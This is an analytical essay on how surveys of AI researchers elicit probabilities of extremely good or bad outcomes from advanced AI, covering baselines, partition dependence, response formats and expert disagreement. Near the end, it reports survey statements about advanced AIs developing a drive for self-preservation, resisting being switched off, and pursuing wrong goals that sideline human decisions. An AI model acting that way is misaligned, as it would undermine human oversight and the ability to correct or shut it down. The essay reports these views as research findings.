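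The choice of baseline can reverse a respondent's answer. Suppose the quality of human life is 100 today and will be 200 in 2150 with HLMI. It would have reached 300 without HLMI, and could have reached 2,000 if wiser people had controlled HLMI. A respondent could reasonably call this future good because life is twice as good as today, bad because it is a third worse than it would have been without HLMI, or extremely bad because it is only a tenth as good as it could have been.

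In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, ran the survey with the most demanding baseline. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

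"Could have been" also needs a definition, and Bensinger gave one for the research question. He asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that had made a huge effort on AI safety, such as one where ten thousand top researchers had worked on it for 200 years, and not with a perfect world that God had handed to humanity. He didn't define it for the other question, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare.

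Another respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the phrase confusing because it could describe either a wonderful future that fell short of what was possible or the destruction of the world. This person tried to answer somewhere between the two readings and would have given a lower number if only destruction had counted. A third answered 50% to the question about AI systems but thought that a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. These respondents thought about AI risk for a living, and Bensinger had given them explanatory notes.

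The medians of 20% and 30% are much higher than ESPAI's 5% for "extremely bad", but the baseline can't explain the whole difference. Bensinger surveyed people who had chosen to work on AI risk, while ESPAI invited authors from across the field. His questions also didn't assume that HLMI would exist. No survey has tested the different baselines on the same group of researchers, so the size of the baseline's effect is unknown.

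### A comfortable humanity that no longer governs itself

Four researchers who expect the same future could put it in four different categories. For example, they might all expect that by 2150 everyone will have a good home, excellent medicine and plenty of free time, and that AI systems will run the governments, companies and courts. These systems would treat people kindly, but no human decision would affect anything important, and people could not take back control if they wanted to.

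| Category | Compared with | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | Life today | Poverty and most diseases have disappeared, which is surely rapid growth in human flourishing. |
| On balance good | Life today | The gains are enormous, but losing self-government is a serious cost. |
| On balance bad | The same period without HLMI | People would have become prosperous anyway, if more slowly, and would have kept control. |
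| Extremely bad | The best future humanity could have had | Humanity has lost for good the power to choose its own path. |

None of the four misread the form. The first two use the same baseline and differ only in how much they value self-government, so stating a baseline would not remove all disagreement.

Now suppose that the four agree about every probability. They each give this future 30%, a thriving and self-governing humanity 60%, and extinction 10%. All of them count the thriving future as extremely good and extinction as extremely bad. Their answers for "extremely bad" are then

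10%, 10%, 10% and 40%,

with a mean of 17.5%. Anyone reading the results would conclude that one researcher is far more pessimistic than the others, when in fact all four expect the same things to happen.

The extinction questions don't solve this problem, because respondents also have to decide whether a comfortable but powerless humanity has suffered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The disempowerment is certainly permanent, and the researcher who chose "on balance bad" might think it severe enough to count. That researcher would then answer 10 + 30 = 40% to an extinction question after giving only 10% to "extremely bad". If enough respondents reason this way, it could explain part of the gap between the 2023 means of 9% and 16.2%. The word "similarly" counts against this reading, since disempowerment as severe as extinction ought to be extremely bad. AI Impacts has published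 the anonymised 2023 answers, which show how many people gave the extinction question a higher number than "extremely bad", but not why.

Researchers do take futures like these seriously. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents to the 2023 survey how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 47% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about near-full automation of labour that "leaves most people economically powerless", and more than 30% thought so about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in making decisions. But a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't distinguish between these reasons. The answers also don't show which outcome category a respondent would choose for either scenario.

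### Good for whom?

"Extremely good" has the same baseline problem, and its example, rapid growth in human flourishing, adds another. The question is about the long run, but rapid growth, unlike human extinction, may not be permanent. Flourishing might grow rapidly for thirty years and then stall or collapse, and a respondent has to decide whether that would count as "extremely good".

The question is also about "humanity" as a whole and doesn't specify how to weigh people who gain against people who lose. Suppose ten people each have a well-being score of 10, and advanced AI raises one person's score to 200 but lowers the other nine to 8. Total well-being nearly triples, from 100 to 272, although nine of the ten people are worse off. One researcher could call this extremely good and another could call it bad. In 2023, 71% of respondents thought this kind of outcome, in which AI worsens economic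 inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Respondents may also disagree about who counts as part of humanity. Someone who includes future generations might accept decades of upheaval that leave everyone born later much better off, but someone who counts only people alive today might not. Animals and AI systems seem to fall outside the question, so a respondent who followed the wording closely could answer "extremely good" even if people thrived while animals suffered more than ever.

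AI Impacts has not published a check on "extremely good" like the one it made for "extremely bad". There is no stand-alone question to compare the answers with, such as one about the probability that AI will end poverty or double healthy lifespans. This gap affects more of the probability than the ambiguity about "extremely bad" does, because respondents in 2023 put an average of 23% on "extremely good" and 9% on "extremely bad". An easy first step would be to sort the comments that people left on the 2022 AI Impacts form by the baseline and the groups of people they mention.

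## How do the number and wording of the categories change the answers?

People who are unsure how to divide 100% among several possibilities tend to give each a similar share, so their answers depend on how many categories the form lists. Psychologists call this partition dependence. With five categories, an equal share is 20%. Most AI researchers gave "extremely bad" less than that, so the five-category question probably raises their answers for it. A stand-alone question about extinction may raise them further. We can't tell from the ESPAI results how large these effects are, because AI Impacts gave all respondents the same five categories. Measuring them would require a survey that gave different lists to randomly chosen groups.

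### Two ways to ask about the hottest day

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) demonstrated partition dependence with pairs of questions that mean the same thing. In one pair, the first question asks for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, and the second asks for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, so an even split gives 50%. The second suggests seven, one for each day, so an even split gives about 14%. People's answers leaned towards the even split suggested by the wording they saw.

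Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, compiled the results of those experiments before repeating most of them. On three questions about weather, sport and share prices, 49% of answers in the original experiments matched an even split across many possibilities when the wording suggested that split, compared with 19% when the wording suggested only two possibilities. The effect remained in another study that gave participants relevant information, an excerpt from a job candidate's recommendation letter. Their median probability that the candidate would succeed was 40% under the two-way wording and 23% under the wording that suggested a whole field of candidates. These studies had only 20 to 74 people per wording, so the exact figures are unreliable.

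Ding and Feldman put updated versions of the questions to 603 Americans online:

| Question | Mean, two-way wording (even split 50%) | Mean, many-way wording | Even split, many-way wording | Implied pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday will be the hottest day | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% | 0.15 |
| One of seven teams will win a sports title | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% | 0.08 |
| One of 30 shares will rise the most | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% | 0.04 |
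| The hottest day will be one of a group of five | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% | 0.47 |
| A candidate will get the job | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% | 0.31 |

The last column, calculated from their results, divides the difference between the two means by the difference between the two even splits. For the hottest day, this is (31.9 − 26.7) ÷ (50 − 14.3) = 0.15. A value of 0 would mean the wording had no effect, and a value of 1 would mean everyone gave the even split instead of their own beliefs. The question about the group of five days is a useful check because its many-way even split is higher than 50%. The answers to it moved up instead of down, as expected if the even split influences them.

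The difference on the share-price question could easily be due to chance. Ding and Feldman also found no effect on a choice between a safe payment and a bet, although Fox and Rottenstreich had found one in 2003. Ding and Feldman call their replication "mostly successful", with weaker effects than in the original study. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an online record of replications, lists it as "mixed", and either label is defensible. The replication may have weakened the effect by asking everyone for the probability that each event would *not* happen, which encourages people to think about the full range of possibilities.

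### Does expertise remove the effect?

These experiments only implied a set of possibilities, whereas the five-category question lists them. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found that people's probabilities leaned towards an even split over whichever events the form listed. They suggest that people typically start with equal probabilities and adjust them too little.

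People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes getting sound probabilities from other people, still showed some. Fox and Clemen concluded that older explanations, including that listed events come to mind more easily and that people read the categories differently, could not fully account for the results.

AI researchers know a great deal about how AI systems work, but nobody has had practice predicting how machines that outdo humans at everything will affect humanity in the long run. On that subject, they may be closer to novices than their job titles suggest.

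The way a question is put does affect the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how probable HLMI was within set numbers of years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach set probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away. But some changes make no difference. A random half of the respondents who rated the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on biases in AI, and their ratings were no different from the other half's.

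More careful survey design may not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number, and their ranges also shifted with how the outcomes were divided into categories. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) found that people's starting points still affected their answers in a carefully designed questionnaire. It proposes estimating the bias with a model and correcting for it afterwards.

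### Naming more possibilities

Tversky and Koehler proposed another reason why lists matter in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

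support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Suppose "an extremely bad outcome" has a support of 5 and "any other outcome" has 95. The judged probability of an extremely bad outcome is 5 ÷ 100 = 5%. Tversky and Koehler call listing the specific outcomes within a category "unpacking" it. Unpacking "an extremely bad outcome" might raise its support to 8, because the list would remind people of dangers they had overlooked or make familiar ones more vivid. The judged probability would then be 8 ÷ 103 = 7.8%. If the form instead unpacked "any other outcome" and this raised its support from 95 to 150, the probability of an extremely bad outcome would fall to 5 ÷ 155 = 3.2%.

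Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same task with three more diagnoses listed, including appendicitis. Doctors given the short list assigned an average of 50% to "none of the above". Those given the long list assigned 69% to the same possibilities, which were now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above".

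The probability doctors gave to gastroenteritis fell from 31% with three categories to 16% with six, although the patient was the same. These figures are close to even shares, 33% and 17%, so a default of splitting probability evenly could explain them as well as unpacking does. But the probability of ectopic pregnancy, calculated by subtraction, fell only from about 19% to about 15%, so the doctors can't simply have divided the total evenly among the categories.

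Redelmeier and colleagues also tried stand-alone questions. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and randomly gave each of them one of four possible futures to judge:

- He dies during this hospital stay: 14%
- He survives the stay but dies within a year: 26%
- He lives for more than one year but less than ten: 55%
- He survives for more than ten years: 69%

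Exactly one of these outcomes must happen to the man, but the average estimates add up to 164%. Each group overestimated the probability of its assigned outcome compared with the frequencies in the medical literature.

If AI researchers are like these physicians, their answers to stand-alone questions about extinction, such as ESPAI's, are too high, because each question names one outcome and leaves the others unspecified. But when Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students for the probability that the same patient would survive his stay, or that he would die during it, the two averages added to 99%. So focusing on an outcome doesn't by itself inflate its probability when the alternative is a single, equally clear possibility. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, also found sets of judged probabilities that summed to too little,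 which support theory doesn't allow.

The question "extinction or not" probably falls somewhere between the two hospital examples. It has two options, like the questions the students answered, but "not extinction" covers everything from a golden age to a ruinous war and is much less clear than "he survives his stay".

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the number of categories could matter. Suppose a respondent's answer is a mixture of the even-split default and what the respondent really believes:

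answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

Here *n* is the number of categories and *w* is the weight on the default, between 0 and 1. If a researcher believes an extremely bad outcome has a 2% chance and w = 0.2, that belief contributes 0.8 × 2% = 1.6 percentage points to the answer, whatever categories the form uses. The default contributes the rest.

| Form | Contribution of the default | Total answer for extremely bad outcomes |
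|---|---|---|
| Five categories | 0.2 × 20% = 4% | 5.6% |
| Two categories (it happens or it doesn't) | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 11.6% |
| Six categories, with "extremely bad" split in two | 0.2 × 33.3% = 6.7% | 8.3% |

In this illustration, the same belief produces three answers, the largest more than twice the smallest. Nobody has estimated *w* for AI researchers from these numbers. I used 0.2 because it is a convenient value within the range of 0.04 to 0.47 implied by the replication of the hottest-day experiments.

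The default also pulls high answers down. If the researcher believes an extremely good outcome has a 60% chance, the five-category answer will be 4 + 48 = 52%. The form would therefore understate the confidence of both strong optimists and strong pessimists.

Other models make different predictions, especially about answers of 0%. In the formula above, nobody with a positive *w* can answer 0%, yet a quarter of ESPAI respondents gave "extremely bad" a 0% chance in 2022. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) proposes that people have a definite belief but also want to stay noncommittal, so they report probabilities that balance closeness to their belief against an even spread. With the usual measure of closeness, which the paper uses, an outcome they consider impossible stays at 0% however noncommittal they are. The respondents who answered 0% may therefore still have had the bias.

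### What this could mean for the AI surveys

The median answer for "extremely bad" in 2023 was 5%. In the simple model, quite different beliefs could lie behind a 5% answer on a five-category form:

| Weight on the even split | Belief behind an answer of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0% |

Someone who answers 5% cannot be giving the default a weight above 0.25, because the default alone would then contribute more than 5%. But a modest weight is enough to make their belief several times smaller than their answer. This is the main reason to be careful with the 5%, since a fixed pull toward the default distorts small probabilities most in relative terms.

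The finding that researchers are more hopeful than fearful is much more robust. If every respondent gave the default a weight of 0.2, removing it from the 2023 means would raise the combined probability of the two good categories from 52% to 55% and lower that of the two bad ones from 27% to 24%. "Extremely bad" alone would fall from 9% to about 6%.

Partition dependence might also explain the puzzling gap in 2023 between the mean for the basic extinction question (16.2%) and the mean for "extremely bad" (9%). The extinction question has two possible outcomes instead of five, which raises the even split from 20% to 50%. In the model, a gap of 7.2 points therefore requires a plausible weight of 7.2 ÷ 30 = 0.24 on the even split.

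However, the explanation doesn't fit two other facts. In 2022, the gap between the same questions was only 1.7 points, which implies a weight of 0.06, though the sample was small that year and the gap could be several points off. The medians were also identical in both waves, at 5%. If everyone had a weight of 0.24, nobody could have answered less than 12% to a two-way question.

So the format can't have affected everyone equally. If a minority answered about 50% while most people gave a small number regardless of the format, the mean would rise and the median would barely move. Responses also varied on the weather question in Ding and Feldman's replication. Under the two-way wording, 19% of people answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered within five points of one in seven, as if they had ignored the wording and counted the days. AI researchers probably vary as much in how they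 respond to the format.

The respondents may instead have been uncertain, with little bias in their answers. In 2023, every mean except the one for "extremely bad" was within ten points of an even split. A person who had thought hard and concluded that almost anything could happen would give similar numbers. Averaging the answers of people who were each sure of a different outcome would produce the same pattern. A single set of five percentages is not enough to distinguish these cases.

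Changing the list could. Suppose AI Impacts randomly gave half of its respondents a sixth category by splitting "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes". If respondents had firm beliefs, the two new categories would together get the same average as the old one. With a weight of 0.2, they would get 2.7 points more. A survey with 2,700 respondents could detect that. If answers vary as widely as they did for the basic extinction question, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the difference is

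23 × √(1/1,350 + 1/1,350) ≈ 0.9 points,

so the expected rise is about three times the size of a typical chance difference. The split would also show how much of "extremely bad" is extinction, a question that the existing surveys leave open.

We could not tell from a rise which of the two answers was better. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, because people discount possibilities that are left unspecified. By that reasoning, listing more kinds of disaster might correct an oversight, but the list would also need more kinds of good outcome, or the extra detail would bias answers towards disaster. No number of categories is neutral, which is a good reason to try several.

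One result suggests that the even-split default isn't very strong. If it were, respondents who had thought least about AI risk should have given "extremely bad" the highest numbers, because people who know little about a subject should lean towards 20% the most. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave the higher numbers. But this is weak evidence, since those respondents may have thought more about it because they were already worried about AI.

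### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format in which people have to write a probability can affect their answers far more than the number of categories does. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways. According to Grace and colleagues, the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. The people who gave the much lower estimates had first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

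For comparison, dividing 5% by a million gives 1 in 20 million. If AI researchers' answers were that unstable, the 5% figure would mean very little. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but think technical training and knowledge of AI may reduce it.

AI Impacts thinks rounding to whole numbers is unlikely to be a big problem. A person whose real guess was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Even if 5% did stand for a minuscule chance, the many answers of 10% or 50% would be hard to explain in the same way. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers do stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but replacing them with those fractions would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

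These are good replies to the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it up. They are less convincing if many respondents have no number in mind and choose one by looking at the scale. The same 5% probability looks small on a scale from 0 to 100 but enormous when it is written as 1 in 20 and compared with the odds of a lightning strike.

AI Impacts also points out that the lower answers are not necessarily better. That seems right, since a list of very rare events could lower estimates just as a percentage scale could raise them. The "1 in X" group received both the examples and the unusual format, so its answers alone can't show which had the larger effect.

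Another argument is that if comparisons with other small probabilities led people to lower their estimates, those who think a lot about AI risk should already have lowered theirs, because they will have come across such probabilities. In ESPAI, their estimates were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. However, people who find the danger remote have less reason to keep thinking about it, so the people who think about it a lot may never have been inclined to give tiny numbers.

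As of October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one experiment that had found the effect. Repeating it with AI researchers would be straightforward. Even a difference a thousandth as large would matter, because it would turn 5% into 0.005% on one version of the form.

### Do the questions presuppose a catastrophe?

Some AI researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks that asking researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. He would prefer careful analysis of each risk and benefit to questions about how much people should worry. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, said that vague talk of extinction is a smokescreen that draws attention away from more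 urgent problems.

Critics also point to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Katja Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also thinks at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

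Neither the funding nor the motives can settle whether the wording changes the answers. The five-category question doesn't strictly presuppose a catastrophe, because respondents can give "extremely bad" 0%, and many do. It also has as many good categories as bad ones, with examples for the best and the worst. The stand-alone extinction questions are more open to Dietterich's objection, because they mention nothing good that AI might do, and support theory implies that naming only one outcome makes it seem more likely.

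Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis and notes that the survey doesn't ask them to justify their predictions. If he is right, the wording matters more, because people without a worked-out view have less reason to depart from a default.

AI Impacts found that among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is further evidence that the 5% median did not come from respondents who were already very worried about AI.

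It doesn't show that the questions had no influence. Fox and Clemen's results on knowledge suggest that a question's format should most affect people who have barely considered the subject. Their 5% could be a rough but genuine belief, or it could be an answer that a percentage scale and the word "extinction" tend to produce in people with no prior opinion.

The published answers to the 2023 survey allow a partial test of whether earlier questions affect later answers. AI Impacts reports that half of the respondents, chosen at random, answered questions about more everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. If thinking about those harms first makes extinction seem more or less likely, the two halves should have given different probabilities to "extremely bad" outcomes.

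## What do averages hide about disagreement among experts?

An average probability combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement among experts. In the 2023 ESPAI, most respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, and their numbers also differed widely from person to person.

Suppose two groups of ten researchers answer the five-category question:

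| Group | Answers for "extremely bad" | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure group | 10% from all ten | 10% | 10% |
| Divided group | 0% from nine, 100% from one | 10% | 0% |

Everyone in the unsure group gives HLMI a 10% chance of ending in disaster. In the divided group, nine people are sure that it won't and one is sure that it will. The average is 10% in both groups, but "Experts see a 10% chance of disaster" would describe nobody in the divided group. The medians differ, at 10% and 0%, but the 0% doesn't reflect the dissenter's view.

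The difference matters to anyone acting on the answers. At least one person in the divided group is completely wrong, so it would be worth having the ten compare their arguments. The unsure group has no such dispute and would need new evidence to become more certain.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

A standard formula splits the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event into these two parts. If the mean probability is p, the total uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and largest when p is 50%. The part due to disagreement is the variance of the answers (their standard deviation squared), and the rest is individual doubt. Both invented groups have a total of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is all doubt in the unsure group and all disagreement in the divided group.

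Grace and colleagues published the standard deviations needed for this calculation for the extinction questions. On the basic question in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 points, so

total = 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136

disagreement = 0.23² = 0.053

Disagreement therefore made up about 39% of the total, and individual doubt the other 61%. Its share was 43% for the loss-of-control question and 40% for the 100-year question. The real respondents fell between the two invented groups, somewhat closer to the unsure one. (People who write 50% when they mean "no idea" inflate both parts, so these shares are rough.)

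Respondents still disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers to the basic question spanned 19 percentage points. The median was 5%, so the top of that range must lie between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of respondents therefore put the risk at 19% or more.

### Optimists who take the worst seriously

Grace and colleagues also looked at how individual respondents combined their answers to the five-category question in October 2023:

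- 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave "extremely bad" at least 5%.
- Of the net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%.
- 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried. Net optimists who gave "extremely bad" at least 5% made up a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%). Altogether, 58% of respondents gave it that much, so net optimists were more than half of that group (33 ÷ 58 = 57%).

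The 64% figure is the least reliable of these because it counts any probability above zero, and some respondents may have entered a small one only because the form listed the category. The figures that use a 5% threshold have less of this problem. One in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 25%.

### Reading a chart with one bar per person

Grace and colleagues plotted 800 randomly chosen answers from 2023 as a row of thin vertical bars, ordered by overall optimism. Each bar has five segments, whose heights show how one respondent divided 100% probability among the five categories.

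Someone who is unsure has a bar with several thick segments, while someone who is certain has a bar with only one. Differences between bars show disagreement. The unsure group would appear as ten bars with the same thin strip for "extremely bad", while the divided group would appear as nine bars without that strip and one bar that is entirely "extremely bad". The chart also shows each category's mean probability, which equals its share of the total area.

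The order of the bars affects what readers can easily see. AI Impacts published the 2022 answers in two orders, by overall optimism and by the probability of "extremely bad". When the bars are sorted by "extremely bad", the middle one shows the median for that category. Sorting by optimism scatters the "extremely bad" segments, because two people can be equally optimistic overall and still disagree about the worst case. AI Impacts warned that its software might have distorted the widths of some bars or left some out, so areas on the 2022 chart are approximate.

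Grace (2017) charted the 2016 answers the same way in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, ordering the columns roughly by optimism to make the chart readable. Any such order requires a rule for turning five probabilities into one number.

### What the optimism score leaves out

The score in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which runs from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", is one such rule. Very different beliefs can produce the same score:

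| Belief | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of "more or less neutral" | 0 | 0 |
| 20% on each category | 0 | 1.4 |
| 50% on each extreme | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | 2 |

The person in the top row expects HLMI to make little difference, while the person in the bottom row expects either a golden age or a catastrophe. Publishing each respondent's standard deviation along with the score would distinguish them. Averaging the scores over many people loses more information, because a group also averages 0 if half its members are certain of one extreme and half are certain of the other.

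The score also contains a value judgement. It treats human extinction as being as bad as rapid growth in human flourishing is good, and as only twice as bad as an outcome that is "on balance bad". The survey didn't ask respondents whether they agreed. Many people would say extinction is much worse than that, since it prevents all later generations from living.

The conclusion depends on this judgement. In 2023 the other four categories contributed

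2 × 0.23 + 1 × 0.29 + 0 × 0.21 − 1 × 0.18 = 0.57

to the average score. With "extremely bad" counted as −2, its mean probability of 9% subtracts 0.18 and leaves 0.39, which looks mildly hopeful. The total reaches zero if "extremely bad" counts as −0.57 ÷ 0.09 = −6.3. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than about three times as bad as flourishing is good should therefore consider the average 2023 answer bad news, even though most respondents thought good outcomes more likely.

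The other four categories contributed 0.57 in both 2022 and 2023, so the score rose only because the mean for "extremely bad" fell. The size of the rise depends on the value assigned to that category. It is 0.10 with a value of −2 and would be 0.50 with −10.

### Do different kinds of experts disagree?

Müller and Bostrom found a notable difference between their "theoretical" groups, attendees of the Thessaloniki and Oxford conferences, and their "technical" groups, the Greek association's members and the most-cited authors. The theoretical groups gave "extremely bad" a mean probability of 22% and the technical groups 7%, weighted by number of responses. But the labels don't fit well, because Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of the Oxford attendees did technical work.

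The Thessaloniki conference attendees were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, while the Oxford conference attendees wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 90% in the Oxford group, 60% in the Thessaloniki group, 55% among the Greek members and 50% among the most-cited authors.

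An expectation of superintelligence might help explain why the Oxford group gave 24% to "extremely bad". It can't explain the Thessaloniki group's 18%, because the Greek members expected superintelligence almost as strongly and gave only 6%. The Oxford group also gave more weight to both extremes, putting 52% on "extremely good" and "extremely bad" together, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors.

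Among respondents in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that those with undergraduate degrees from Asia had higher medians for both good categories than those with degrees from North America, and a lower median for "on balance bad" (10% against 15%). On the extinction questions, however, their median was 10%, twice that of respondents who had studied in North America or Europe. Many people answer either 5% or 10%, so the doubled median may reflect only a small difference in opinion, but "more optimistic" is still a poor summary of this group's views.

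Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, in both directions. This difference could leave the optimism score unchanged, because moving five percentage points of probability from each extreme to neutral changes the score by −2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0. Women were also less likely to respond to the survey, but they made up only about a tenth of the field, so a higher response rate among them would hardly have changed the overall means.

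### How much prior thought matters

The largest reported difference is between respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and those who had thought little about them. According to one table in the paper by Grace and colleagues, 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability above 10%. Another table in the paper gives the first group's median as 5%. The two figures for the first group can't both be right, because if 71% of its members answered above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.

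The 71% also conflicts with the results for the whole sample. The table covers 1,113 people who had thought more and 621 who had thought less, so it implies that

0.71 × 1,113 + 0.34 × 621 ≈ 1,001

of them answered above 10%. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more. That leaves roughly 30 such answers among the other 970 people, or 3%, which is hardly believable.

A plausible explanation is that two numbers were swapped. The table also reports that 41% of those who had thought more gave "extremely *good*" more than 10%. If we swap the 41% and the 71%, and read the threshold as "at least 10%", the table agrees with the published medians. The difference for "extremely bad" would then be 41% against 34%, and people who had thought more would be slightly more likely to give at least 10% to *either* extreme. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check this.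 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reexamined the survey's forecasts of timing but not its outcome categories.

The difference is smaller and more credible on the extinction questions. The median answer was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less, though the first group may have thought more because they were already worried.

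### Most disagreement is within groups

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of 327 people who work on AI for human language, found that answers varied more within demographic groups than between them. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Members of under-represented minorities were more likely to agree, but no demographic trait correlated strongly with any answer.

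The same is probably true of ESPAI. Suppose respondents to the basic extinction question fell into two equally large groups whose means differed by ten points, a bigger gap than most of those above. Each group's mean would be five points from the overall mean, so the difference between the groups would account for 5² = 25 of the total variance of 23² = 529, or less than 5%.

### Reasons that a probability cannot show

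Even people who give the same probability may disagree about why. Suppose two researchers both give the "extremely bad" outcome a 2% chance. One thinks that AI systems will never have goals of their own, and the other thinks that people will always be able to switch them off. Evidence that AI systems were developing their own goals should alarm the first researcher much more than the second.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about such reasons directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10%). About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also attended. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

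Respondents didn't give probabilities. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which Field had written after using a language model to extract common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers. Field found that answers to five of them formed two clusters, which the paper calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI:

| Statement (shortened) | View | Agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
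|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

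People who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. The same correlations would appear if experts' views were spread evenly along a line from one position to the other, so they don't show that experts fall into two separate camps. In the table, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) must have agreed with both. These two views are compatible, since a risk can be real and still be exaggerated.

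Some reasons should affect answers to one survey question but not another. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. That is a reason to give a low answer to a question about catastrophe in the next 30 years, but it shouldn't lower anyone's answer to the five-category question, which assumes that HLMI exists. A belief that people can always turn AI off should lower both answers. Nobody can tell from an answer of 2% whether the respondent applied each reason only where it was relevant.

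Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It is the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The safety researchers know such terms from their work and are unusually worried, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

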